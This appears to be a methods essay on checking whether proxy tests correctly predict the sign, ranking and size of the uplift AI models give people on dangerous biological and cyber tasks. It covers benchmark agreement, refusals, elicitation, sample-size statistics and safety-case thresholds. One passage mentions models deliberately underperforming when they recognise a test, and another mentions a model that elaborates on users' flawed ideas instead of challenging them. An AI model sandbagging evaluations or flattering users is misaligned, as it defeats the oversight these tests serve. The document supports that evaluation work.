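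The researchers then trained every model on examples from each benchmark before testing it, so that all were equally prepared. The average rank correlation between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means that about 88% of pairs of models were in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and one question-answering benchmark's correlation with the rest rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from how well each model's earlier training happened to match each test.

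Similar subject matter was a poor guide to whether rankings would match. Before the extra training, agreement in rankings was 0.55 among mathematics benchmarks but 0.64 between mathematics benchmarks and tests of common-sense reasoning. An evaluator who picks a proxy because it shares the target's subject may therefore get a worse ranking than one who picks a proxy from another subject. This is a problem for Vaccaro and colleagues' plan to judge proxies by their similarity to the target, although their similarity score covers more than subject matter.

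The models in this study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Models that differ so much in size are usually easy to rank. Agreement would probably be lower among a few leading models with similar abilities, which are what dangerous-capability evaluators usually compare.

An evaluator can also build a proxy specifically to predict rankings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* does this by giving a model an expert's written solution and measuring how well the model predicts each successive piece of it. The model doesn't have to solve the problem. The researchers calculated 80 such measures for 18 models and compared the resulting rankings with those on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

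The rank correlation of 0.88 for the best combination of three measures came from choosing them with the results of all six benchmarks in view. When the researchers chose three measures using four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, the average correlation fell to 0.78. A method that combined all 80 measures reached 0.81, while the best single measure averaged 0.54. Ranking the models by how well they predict ordinary web text, a common shortcut, gave only 0.36. (These are Spearman correlations, which are not on the same scale as Kendall's tau.)

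The lower figures are the relevant ones for dangerous-capability evaluation, because evaluators never have the target's results when they choose a proxy. They can copy the method by choosing a proxy on some safe tasks and testing it on others. Success would show that the proxy predicts rankings on unfamiliar safe tasks, but the dangerous task could still differ from all of them. Neither study included people using the models, so both are evidence about how models rank by capability, not by uplift.

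### Why the best model alone may not help people most

A model's solo score includes questions its users could have answered without it. Suppose users can answer 40 of 100 questions by themselves. Model P answers 70 correctly, including 30 that users can't answer. Model Q answers only 60 correctly, but users can't answer 40 of those.

If people use the model's answers only where they have none of their own, they score 70 with P and 80 with Q, so Q gives more uplift despite being the weaker model. If they copied everything the model wrote, they would score 70 with P and 60 with Q, and the solo ranking would be correct. The order of uplift therefore depends partly on how people use the models, which a solo test can't measure.

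Models also differ in how well they handle a confused or mistaken user. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. This tendency might hardly affect its score on well-written test questions, but a novice with a bad plan could lose days. Several testers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that users may simply not notice its mistakes outside their own field.

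The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes a small example of a proxy and a human trial ranking models differently. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Sonnet 4 working alone did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, but in the acquisition trial it gave participants slightly more uplift, even though they had used an early version that was probably weaker. Two longer virology tasks that Anthropic also gave to the models alone ranked all three models in the same order as the human trial. Longer tasks may predict the order of uplift better because they test whether a model can carry a project through. But the gap between the two Sonnet models was small on every measure, so this single example is weak evidence.

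Rankings of models by solo performance and by how much they help people may converge as models do more of the work themselves. In the virology trial, Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human user but with extra tools. The model averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for people using it, and all five of its protocols scored at least as well as the median person's. If users add little to what a model produces, its solo rank should be a reasonable guide to how much it helps them. This is more likely to be the case for written plans than for laboratory work, where a person still has to do everything by hand.

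### Scores near the ceiling

The simplest way for a proxy to lose the order is to become too easy. Suppose the true scores of two models are 95 and 96 out of 100, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, roughly what a test of 53 questions would give at that level. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of the difference is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 points.

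The true difference of 1 point is only 0.24 standard deviations of the difference between measured scores, so the measured scores are in the wrong order about 41% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

If a harder test of the same length gave the models true scores of 60 and 70, each standard error would rise to about 6.5 points, because scores in the middle of the range vary more by chance. But the test would put the models in the wrong order only about 14% of the time, because the gap between them would grow much more than the error.

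Evaluators can recognise this problem when scores bunch near the maximum and the models' order changes between similar tests. The long virology tasks show signs of it. On the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 0.845 and Opus 4.6 at 0.79. On the second, Sonnet 4.5 came last, although only about three points separated the three models. Anthropic reported each model's best result from five attempts, which pushes scores towards the maximum and hides differences in how reliably the models succeed. Average scores would have left more room to rank them.

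A test can still rank models after it has been called saturated. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated in 2025 because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts' average of 22.1%. Once models passed that level, the test could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, but later scores of 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview are still far from the maximum.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, leaving little room for newer models to score higher. Developers then drop the old tests, which makes it harder to compare new models with earlier ones. SecureBio points out that an unbroken series of comparisons is still possible if models and tests overlap. This means giving each new test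 to at least one older model before retiring the test it replaces.

### Refusals and unequal elicitation

If an evaluator scores refusals as zero, the score combines a model's ability with its willingness to answer. Suppose one model refuses 30% of questions and gets 70% of the rest right, and so scores 49%. A second model refuses nothing and gets 55% right. The second ranks higher, but the first may be more capable and could become more dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards.

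This error shows up as a cluster of zeros on the most sensitive questions. Evaluators should report refusals separately and compare models on the questions they all answered. Dropping each model's refusals isn't enough, because a model that refuses the hardest questions would then be graded on an easier test.

Anthropic runs its human trials on versions of its models with the safeguards removed. This avoids most refusals but may change the model in other ways. On one long virology task, the ordinary versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than the versions without safeguards, so Anthropic reported the higher scores. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. It should count if the decision depends on how much the released product helps an ordinary user.

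Unequal elicitation can change the order even when no model refuses. In one programming test, Claude had to make code run faster. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual tools and a 427-fold speedup with experimental ones. The best result for Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's earlier card, was 252-fold. Opus 4.6 therefore ranks below Opus 4.5 with the usual tools but well above it with the experimental ones. These figures are the best of several attempts, which vary a lot by chance, but a more than twofold difference between sets of tools is large enough to determine many rankings.

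An evaluator can look for this problem by giving each model more attempts, better tools or a rewritten prompt and seeing whether the order changes. Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, since a prompt refined on an older model may suit that model best. It is better to spend the same effort on each model and report results at several levels of effort. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has done this. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the reviewers suspected poor elicitation in one automated test of chemical or biological ability but couldn't be certain without more information.

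In human trials, the participants do much of the elicitation themselves, so a model that gives good answers only to carefully written prompts may rank low when novices use it and high when experts do. Each ranking would be correct for that group of users.

### Training for the test

A model can also rank too high because its developer trained it on material that resembles the test. Such a model usually does well on a familiar benchmark but drops several places on new or private questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt propose correcting this by giving every model the same preparation. The resulting order reflects what models could do after further training, so it is the right one if attackers can retrain a model, as they can when its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). If people can use a model only as released, the ranking before the extra training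 is more relevant.

Developers can also leave out training that would make a model more dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* says the model matches or beats the more expensive Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A ranking based on general ability would therefore put Opus 5 too high in those fields. Anthropic attributes any skill Claude Sonnet 5 has at cyber tasks to its general abilities rather than to targeted training, and rates it significantly less capable at those tasks than Mythos 5. General benchmarks are least reliable for ranking dangerous capabilities when developers make different choices about what to train.

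A model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. Evaluators might notice this if the model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones that need the same skills.

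## Testing a proxy against real results: how much data and what pass mark

Evaluators can't run a dangerous target task, so to test whether a proxy gets the sign and order of uplift right, they have to compare its results with those from safe target tasks. For example, they could compare uplift in writing a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure with uplift in carrying out the procedure. If written plans predict the direction of uplift for many harmless procedures, they probably do so for similar dangerous ones, although nobody can check this.

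### The procedure

1. Fix the comparison and the pass mark before collecting data. Evaluators should specify the models, the participants, the control condition, the outcome, and whether they will measure uplift as a ratio or a difference. They should also decide how to treat results too close to zero to have a clear sign. Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before it began, and their analysis plan before they knew which participants had AI. The sign of uplift in that trial depended on the outcome, so an evaluator who chose the outcome afterwards could have made a proxy pass or fail at will. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep a secure register for such plans, because a public one could reveal dangerous methods.

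2. Measure uplift on both tasks for the same models, with people from the same pool and the same kind of control group. It is better to assign each person at random to one task than to have everyone do both, so that the two results don't share the same random noise.

3. Include models or tasks that should show no uplift, so that a proxy that always indicates help can't pass.

4. Estimate how often the proxy and the target agree on sign, and how often they put two models in the same order, with a confidence interval for each. Sign agreement needs separate figures for targets on which AI helps and targets on which it doesn't.

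5. Repeat the test on tasks that played no part in choosing the proxy. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 useless proxies on 12 targets, and each proxy gets each sign right half the time, independently of the others. There is a 78% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more signs right. That proxy would look promising until the evaluator tried it on new targets.

If a proxy ranks models in the wrong order, rescaling its scores won't help. Darmon and colleagues prove that a transformation doesn't change the ranking errors if it keeps distinct scores in the same order, so the evaluator needs a different proxy. A sign error can be easier to fix, because the proxy may rank models correctly but have its zero in the wrong place. But moving the zero in effect creates a new proxy, which the evaluator then has to test on new tasks.

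### A protocol based on task similarity

The protocol from Vaccaro and colleagues judges a proxy partly by its similarity to the target. It covers some of these steps, but evaluators would need to fix several faults in it before using it.

If pₖ and tₖ are the experts' ratings of the proxy and the target on feature k (one of 18), and wₖ is the weight of that feature, the similarity score is

S = Σwₖpₖtₖ / (Σwₖpₖ × Σwₖtₖ).

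The weights appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling every weight halves the score, even though the relative importance of the features hasn't changed. The paper's worked example has a score of 0.78, but the paper doesn't list the weights used. With the paper's ratings and equal weights, the same two tasks score 0.06 if every weight is 1, and 1.08 if the weights add up to 1.

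The next formula converts the score into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59S)).

A score of 0.78 gives the paper's figure of 88%. The two equal-weight scores give 70% and 92%, so an arbitrary choice of scale changes the result considerably. Dividing by √(Σwₖpₖ² × Σwₖtₖ²) would solve this, because the scale of the weights would cancel. With equal weights, the example would score 0.90 whatever the size of those weights.

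Evaluators can replace the illustrative numbers 0.75 and 1.59 with estimates from data only if they know which pairs of tasks turned out to be valid. But the protocol calculates a single correlation across all the pairs, which doesn't show whether any one pair is valid. To calculate a correlation for each pair, evaluators would have to measure several models on both of its tasks. That would take far more work, but they need those measurements anyway to check whether the proxy ranks models correctly.

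A control group with no successes can make the uplift ratio infinite, and a single infinite value makes the correlation impossible to calculate. Evaluators could use the uplift difference instead.

The paper also gives two pass marks. In the main text, a proxy passes if its out-of-sample R² is above 0.25, meaning that it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. The pass mark in the appendix is a correlation of at least 0.25. This is a much lower standard, since a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation, and explaining 25% takes a correlation of about 0.5.

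Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an example for others to refine, and most of the faults are easy to correct. Using correlation as the test is harder to defend if the decision depends on the direction of uplift.

### Why correlation is a weak guarantee of sign

Suppose that uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of r between them. The share of pairs in which they have the same sign is then

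1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

To derive the formula, we measure both uplifts in standard deviations. If the proxy uplift is X, the target uplift is rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is random variation unrelated to X. On a graph of Z against X, a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The proxy uplift changes sign across one line through the centre, and the target uplift across another. These lines meet at an angle of arccos(r), and the uplifts have different signs only in the two wedges with that angle. The wedges take up arccos(r)/π of all directions, so the signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

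At the appendix's pass mark, a correlation of 0.25, the signs agree in 58% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, they agree in 67%. Agreement in 90% of pairs requires a correlation of about 0.95.

The figures change if the average uplift isn't zero. The table below gives the share of pairs with matching signs in three situations.

| Correlation | Both averages zero | Both averages one standard deviation above zero | Proxy average one standard deviation above zero, target average zero |
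|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 77% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 94% | 66% |

When AI usually helps on both tasks, even an unrelated proxy matches the target's sign 73% of the time. But AI helps on 84% of those targets, so an evaluator who ignored the proxy and always predicted help would be right more often than one who relied on a proxy with a correlation of 0.5. When AI helps on average on the proxy but not on the target, the signs agree at most 66% of the time, even if the correlation is perfect.

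Data from Meta allow a rough check of the formula. Darmon and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that predicts nonpayment, an outcome that otherwise takes more than 60 days to observe. They compared the predicted and actual effects of 27 treatments from 22 past experiments. The R² was 0.82, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.91. For effects centred on zero, the formula then gives 86% agreement in sign. The signs agreed for 23 of the 27 treatments, or 85%. The match is probably partly luck, because the sample is small and Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential information.

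Meta also uses this proxy in a way that is close to a sign criterion. The proxy predicted individual outcomes poorly, and its predictions of effect size in experiments left out of the fit were too inaccurate to pass. But Darmon and colleagues judged it safe for deciding whether a treatment's effect was positive, though not for measuring its size. An uplift proxy could likewise be useful without predicting which volunteers will succeed, as long as it gets the difference between the groups right. But four wrong signs in 27 cases may be too many for a decision about weapons, even if that error rate is acceptable for a business decision.

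### How many pairs a test needs

An evaluator can measure sign agreement directly by counting how often the proxy and target results have the same sign, but this takes many pairs of results. If a proxy agreed with the target 90% of the time, the chance of 29 agreements in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. An evaluator who observes 29 independent pairs without a disagreement can therefore claim at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. The same claim takes 46 pairs if one disagrees and 61 if two disagree.

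| Pairs that agree | Agreement an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
| 11 of 12 | At least 66% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |
| 23 of 27 | At least 69% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |

A proxy that gets the direction of uplift wrong a third of the time could still agree with real results in 11 of 12 comparisons, or 92%. The pass mark should therefore apply to the lower bound of the confidence interval, not the observed percentage.

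This makes the test hard to pass even for good proxies. A proxy whose true agreement rate with the target is 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 pairs without a disagreement. It would need nearly 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of demonstrating at least 90% agreement. A pass mark of 80% agreement is more realistic, since 14 pairs without a disagreement are enough, and the same proxy would manage that about half the time. Evaluators need this many pairs for targets on which AI helps and as many again for targets on which it doesn't, because a proxy has to give the right result for both.

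Estimating a correlation doesn't take much less data. If 12 pairs of proxy and real results give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the proxy might be excellent or useless. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero requires about 120 pairs.

How strongly a correct ranking supports a proxy depends on how many models the evaluator compares. Three models have six possible rankings, so a proxy that ranked them at random would put all three in the right order one time in six. With four models, the chance is one in 24. A perfect ranking of four models is therefore reasonable evidence that the proxy does better than chance, but a perfect ranking of three is not. Neither is evidence that the proxy would rank a new model correctly 90% of the time.

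Counting every possible comparison as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is. Five models give ten comparisons between two models, but a proxy that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Pairs of tasks that share models have a similar problem. If evaluators measure six models on five pairs of tasks, they get 30 results, but a strong model probably helps on all five targets, so its five results partly repeat one another. If the correlation between results from the same model is 0.5, a standard correction divides 30 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, leaving the equivalent of ten independent results. Ten results without a disagreement support a claim of only 74% agreement. Even ten is probably too high, because the correction doesn't allow for the tasks that the models share.

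Evaluators can account for shared models and tasks by resampling. They repeatedly draw whole models or whole task pairs at random from the data, recalculate the agreement each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval. Darmon and colleagues recommend a similar method when there are fewer than about 30 separate settings. They consider comparisons across fewer than five settings unreliable and say estimates are typically stable with ten or more.

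Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have far less data than this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists human uplift studies published since 2023, including a planning exercise with 15 teams, an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and an Anthropic laboratory trial with 8. These studies used different models and people, so an evaluator can't pair a proxy result from one with a target result from another.

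### When the target result has the wrong sign

The sample sizes above assume that the target result always has the right sign, but a small trial can easily give the wrong one. Suppose AI raises success on the target by 2 percentage points, and the trial measures this with a standard error of 4 points. The true effect is then only half a standard error above zero, so 31% of such trials would show AI lowering success.

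Even a perfect proxy would seem to fail in those cases. If the proxy trial has the same true effect as the real trial and is just as noisy, their results agree on sign only 57% of the time. Adding more pairs of equally small trials would only measure that misleading 57% more precisely. Reducing the share of wrong signs from 31% to 5% takes almost 11 times as many participants in each trial.

These numbers are close to those of a real trial. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift ratio of 1.32 for the core laboratory tasks. If that is the true ratio, AI would raise completion from the control group's 6.6% to 8.7%, or about 2 points. With about 75 people in each group, the standard error of the difference at those success rates is about 4 points, so the sign of the trial's primary outcome is a poor test of any proxy unless AI's true effect is much larger.

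Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, introduced a measure of this problem called the Type S error rate, which is easy to misread because it covers only statistically significant estimates. It is the probability that such an estimate has the wrong sign. In the example with a 2-point effect, this is about 9%, compared with 31% for all estimates. The rate is lower because an estimate must be at least 7.8 points from zero to be significant, and most estimates that far from zero are positive. But significant estimates are also at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect, an exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin call a Type M (magnitude) error.

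An evaluator might therefore use only significant target results. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) partly supports this. At the usual 5% significance level, the share of significant results with the wrong sign is negligible once statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, exceeds about 30%. But the trial in the example has only 8% power, so the evaluator would have to ignore 92 of every 100 such trials. The rest would mostly come from targets on which AI has a large effect, where a proxy is most likely to be right anyway.

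Treating a non-significant result as "no uplift" would be worse. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI really did double the odds, an evaluator who required a significant benefit in the laboratory would have a 64% chance of rejecting a proxy that correctly indicated uplift. If the evaluator required only more successes in the AI group than in the control group, that chance would fall to about 13%.

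Studies with thousands of participants can have the same problem if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin reanalysed a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on births suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the difference 25-fold on average. Gelman and Carlin conclude that researchers should base the expected effect on outside evidence, not on the study's own result, and warn that researchers tend to be optimistic. Hong and colleagues were too optimistic when they planned their trial.

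Evaluators can also rank models in the wrong order when they compare them on benchmarks. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that a statistically significant difference between two language models is more likely to have the wrong sign when the test is short, when the true difference is small, and when the models tend to get different questions right. Giving every model the same questions reduces noise, but less so if the models have very different strengths.

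Some statisticians object to treating the sign as the main question. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Toffalini and Altoè (2026) argue that Gelman and Carlin's measures have fewer uses than people think, and recommend testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size instead of whether it differs from zero. This is a good way to handle target results with an unclear sign. An evaluator could decide in advance that an uplift below 3 points doesn't matter, then sort the targets into those with uplift clearly above 3 points, those with uplift clearly below, and those where the trial result is unclear. The evaluator would score the proxy only on the clear cases but report the number of unclear ones, so readers could see how much evidence the score leaves out.

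The number of participants needed depends heavily on the smallest uplift the trial must detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, that takes about 80 people in each group, roughly the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 as reliably takes about 2,400 in each group. A trial with 80 people per group can therefore show whether a proxy missed a large uplift, but not whether it got the direction of a modest one right.

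Confirming that AI makes no difference also takes many participants. If 5% succeed in both groups, an evaluator needs about 325 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that uplift lies within 5 percentage points of zero. This is a strong reason to include a model so weak that nobody doubts it makes no difference.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the sample size needed to detect an uplift by about half. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 because they think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The stricter level makes sense for a headline claim that AI helps people do something dangerous. In validation, it would mainly turn correct signs into unclear ones, so evaluators should report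 the full interval for every target.

Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that most studies of real uplift will be too small to have much statistical power, and want researchers to combine the numbers with observations of what participants did. This is sensible advice for understanding a single trial. If participants failed because a model gave them the wrong materials list, for example, an evaluator can check whether the proxy tests that step. But observations can't establish how often a proxy predicts the right direction of uplift, so an evaluator with three small trials should describe the proxy as plausible rather than validated.

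### What online experiments have that uplift studies lack

Technology companies can validate proxies properly because they have run so many experiments. Zito and colleagues at Google had data from hundreds of past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used 123 Netflix experiments, each comparing versions of a product, to assess which rule for choosing the winner would have done most for the company's main long-term goal.

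Their method adds up the effects on the long-term outcome of every change that a proxy would have led the company to adopt. A wrong sign therefore lowers the total a lot if the effect is large, but hardly at all if it is near zero. For most decisions, this is a better measure than counting matching signs, and it is also less sensitive to targets whose sign is unclear. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could similarly add up the consequences of missed dangers and false alarms, though those consequences are much harder to quantify than subscriber numbers.

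Chou and colleagues also show how much shared noise can flatter a useless proxy. When the same people supply both measurements, the covariance between the estimated effects is

true covariance + 2 × (covariance between one person's two outcomes) / (people per group).

Users who click a lot also tend to keep their subscriptions. If one group happens to contain more of these users, both clicks and retention will be higher in that group, even if the change being tested affects neither. A company that trusted this pattern might fill its pages with clickbait, which raises clicks without making anyone stay. The part of the covariance caused by this chance imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, but not as the company adds more experiments of the same size.

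This is a much bigger problem for uplift studies than for Netflix. The false part is 100 times as large with 10 people per group as with 1,000, so a study with groups of 10 could find a strong relationship between plan and laboratory results that had nothing to do with AI.

Netflix solves this by splitting the participants in each experiment into two parts. It uses data from one part to see which version the proxy would choose, and data from the other to measure how well that version did on the long-term outcome. Because the two parts contain different people, the same chance differences can't affect both the choice and the measurement. Using this method to evaluate its rules, Netflix found that a new one increased the estimated total benefit by 33%, and adopted it. An uplift study with 75 people per group could be split like this, but one with five or ten could not. Splitting participants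 protects only against chance differences between people, so evaluators still have to hold back whole tasks to find out whether a proxy works for a new kind of task.

Unlike evaluators of dangerous capabilities, companies can also wait for the real outcome. Netflix can see who cancels, and Meta can wait 60 days to see who pays. Online experiments tend to test small changes to the same product, while a new AI model may help people in ways that earlier ones did not, so a proxy that passed on 30 older models could fail on the next one.

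Darmon and colleagues found that teams often couldn't validate a proxy because nobody had recorded it when the real outcome was measured. To avoid this problem, whoever pays for a laboratory trial should also run the cheap proxies at the same time, on the same models and with people from the same pool. Developers withdraw old models, and nobody can collect a missing proxy result once the model is gone.

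## Making decisions when the proxy misstates the size of uplift

A proxy can get the sign of uplift right, rank every model correctly and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose three models have uplift ratios of 1.5, 3 and 6 on a proxy, but their real ratios are 1.05, 1.2 and 4. The proxy ratio doubles from each model to the next, but the second model is really barely more useful than the first, and the third is far more useful than both.

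### Thresholds that trigger too early or too late

Suppose a developer's policy requires stricter safeguards at a real ratio of 3. If the developer applies that threshold to the proxy, the second model triggers the safeguards even though its real ratio is only 1.2. After measuring that real ratio in a trial, the developer might conclude that the proxy overstates ratios by a factor of 2.5 and raise the proxy threshold to 7.5. The third model, which scores 6 on the proxy, would then not trigger the safeguards despite a real ratio of 4. The same correction would turn the first model's proxy ratio of 1.5 into 0.6, which wrongly suggests that the model makes people less likely to succeed.

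A published result can also be hard to compare with a threshold. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 5% of people could do this without AI, the uplift ratio would be about 4.0. If 40% could, it would be about 1.9. The same odds ratio could therefore mean an uplift above or below a threshold of 3, and it also leaves open how much a written protocol helps in a laboratory.

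A developer also can't weigh the costs and benefits of safeguards without knowing the size of uplift. Suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year. If they all use a model that multiplies their chance of success by 1.2, it rises by $0.4 billion, and if the model multiplies it by 4, it rises by $6 billion. A safeguard that removes the uplift but costs legitimate users $1 billion a year is worth having for the second model but not the first. Knowing only which model gives more uplift would help a developer who could protect just one of them, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether either needs protecting.

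### Compounding and bottlenecks

A proxy often covers one step of a longer task, and small relative gains on each step can compound into a large one. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.5⁵ = 3.1% to 0.6⁵ = 7.8%. A test of any single step would understate the ratio, which is 1.2 for the step and 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, for the whole attack. It would also overstate the difference, which is 10 percentage points for the step and 4.7 for the whole attack.

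Compounding is weaker when people can retry. With three attempts at each step, AI raises the chance of completing the attack from 51% to 72%, a ratio of 1.4. Compounding is also weaker when the same people tend to succeed at every step. In the extreme case, half of the participants can complete every step and half can complete none. If AI moves a tenth of all participants from the second group to the first, the ratio is 1.2 both for one step and for all five.

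The 2025 laboratory trial gives some idea of how wrong an evaluator could be by multiplying success rates on separate tasks. Anyone who completed both molecular cloning and virus production had completed all three core tasks, because virus production required cell culture. Multiplying the success rates for cloning and virus production gives a prediction that 2.2% of people without AI and 2.8% of people with it would complete all three, a ratio of 1.3. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a ratio of 0.8. Too few people completed all three to tell much about AI's effect, but in both groups more did so than would be expected if success at cloning and virus production were independent, so people who succeeded at one were probably more likely to succeed at the other.

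AI may have no effect on some steps. If the five-step attack also requires a material that only one person in ten can obtain, success falls to 0.31% without AI and 0.78% with it. The ratio is still 2.5, but the difference shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to about 0.5. A proxy that leaves out this bottleneck can get the ratio right while overstating the difference tenfold. CSIS gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so it helps an ordinary person much less than a state that already has them. If the people who can get past a bottleneck are mostly experts who gain little from AI, the ratio shrinks too.

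Usefulness can also jump once models reach a certain level of ability, and the proxy score may not show where that level is. Suppose a procedure requires 20 correct decisions, any mistake ruins it, and a novice follows the model's advice. Three models give correct advice on 80%, 89% and 98% of decisions, so their proxy scores rise in equal steps of 9 points. The novice's chance of finishing rises from 1% to 10% to 67%. SecureBio gives coding agents as a real example, since people adopted them rapidly once they were good enough for many practical tasks. It doubts that anyone can say in advance where such a level lies in biology.

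### An argument that needs a calibrated threshold

The cyber safety case from Goemans and colleagues makes an argument for safety that depends on more than sign and order. In one branch, the developer has to show that AI can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a hidden string of text in a computer system, stand in for finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Each set has a performance threshold for each type of attacker. If people with the model stay below the apprentice threshold, the developer concludes that this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

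That conclusion holds only if the threshold is in the right place, and a proxy can misplace the threshold even if it gets everything else right. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Success on the challenges | Success on a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 10% | 4% |
| Non-experts with AI | 25% | 9% |
| Apprentices with internet search | 35% | 8% |

AI helps on both tasks, and the uplift ratios are similar, at 2.5 and 2.25. But non-experts with AI perform well below the apprentices on the challenges and slightly above them on the real network. The developer would declare the model safe based on the challenges, even though it gives dangerous uplift by the safety case's definition.

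Goemans and colleagues recommend testing both groups on the challenges with internet search alone. This would establish the 10% and 35% accurately but would not correct the error, because nobody would have measured apprentices on a real network. They also suggest asking experts, or testing how well someone can use the results of one test to predict what will happen under different conditions. They concede that a shortage of reliable data on human uplift makes this kind of safety case less credible.

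Combining the two sets of challenges raises a further problem, an interaction effect. An attack requires both finding a weakness and exploiting it, so non-experts with AI can fall below the threshold on one set and still complete more attacks than apprentices. A developer who finds failure on one set reassuring enough could miss this. Suppose apprentices succeed at each step 35% of the time, while non-experts with AI succeed at finding weaknesses 60% of the time and at exploiting them 30% of the time. If the two steps are independent, apprentices complete the whole attack about 12% of the time and non-experts with AI complete it 18% of the time, despite being below the threshold for exploitation.

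The safety case also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead. If an argument rested on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66%. On present evidence, a claim that a threshold matches real-world ability would deserve a probability much lower than 95%.

### How developers word their thresholds

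Developers can partly avoid the problem by not putting a number on uplift. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The policy gives no ratio or percentage for "significantly". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

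If a proxy shows that AI helps, someone still has to decide whether the real help is significant, even if no number is reported. Two careful people could disagree about this even with the same proxy ratio of 3.

The higher threshold is easier to express as a comparison. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to develop a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. In principle, an evaluator could check this by comparing a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. The proxy would only have to rank the two teams correctly, without measuring how much the model helps. No existing uplift study of novices provides that ranking.

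The same policy does use a number for automated AI research, where one way to cross the threshold is to double the rate of AI progress. A number is more practical there because Anthropic can observe the outcome itself, which nobody can do for weapons.

When the size of uplift is unknown, a developer can also act as if it were large. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The company later activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 precautions, and Epoch AI judged that decision largely justified because the available benchmarks left the real risk so uncertain. Assuming large uplift is reasonable as a temporary measure, but if the policy were permanent, any proxy result above zero would lead to the same safeguards, however little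 the model helped.

### What order alone permits

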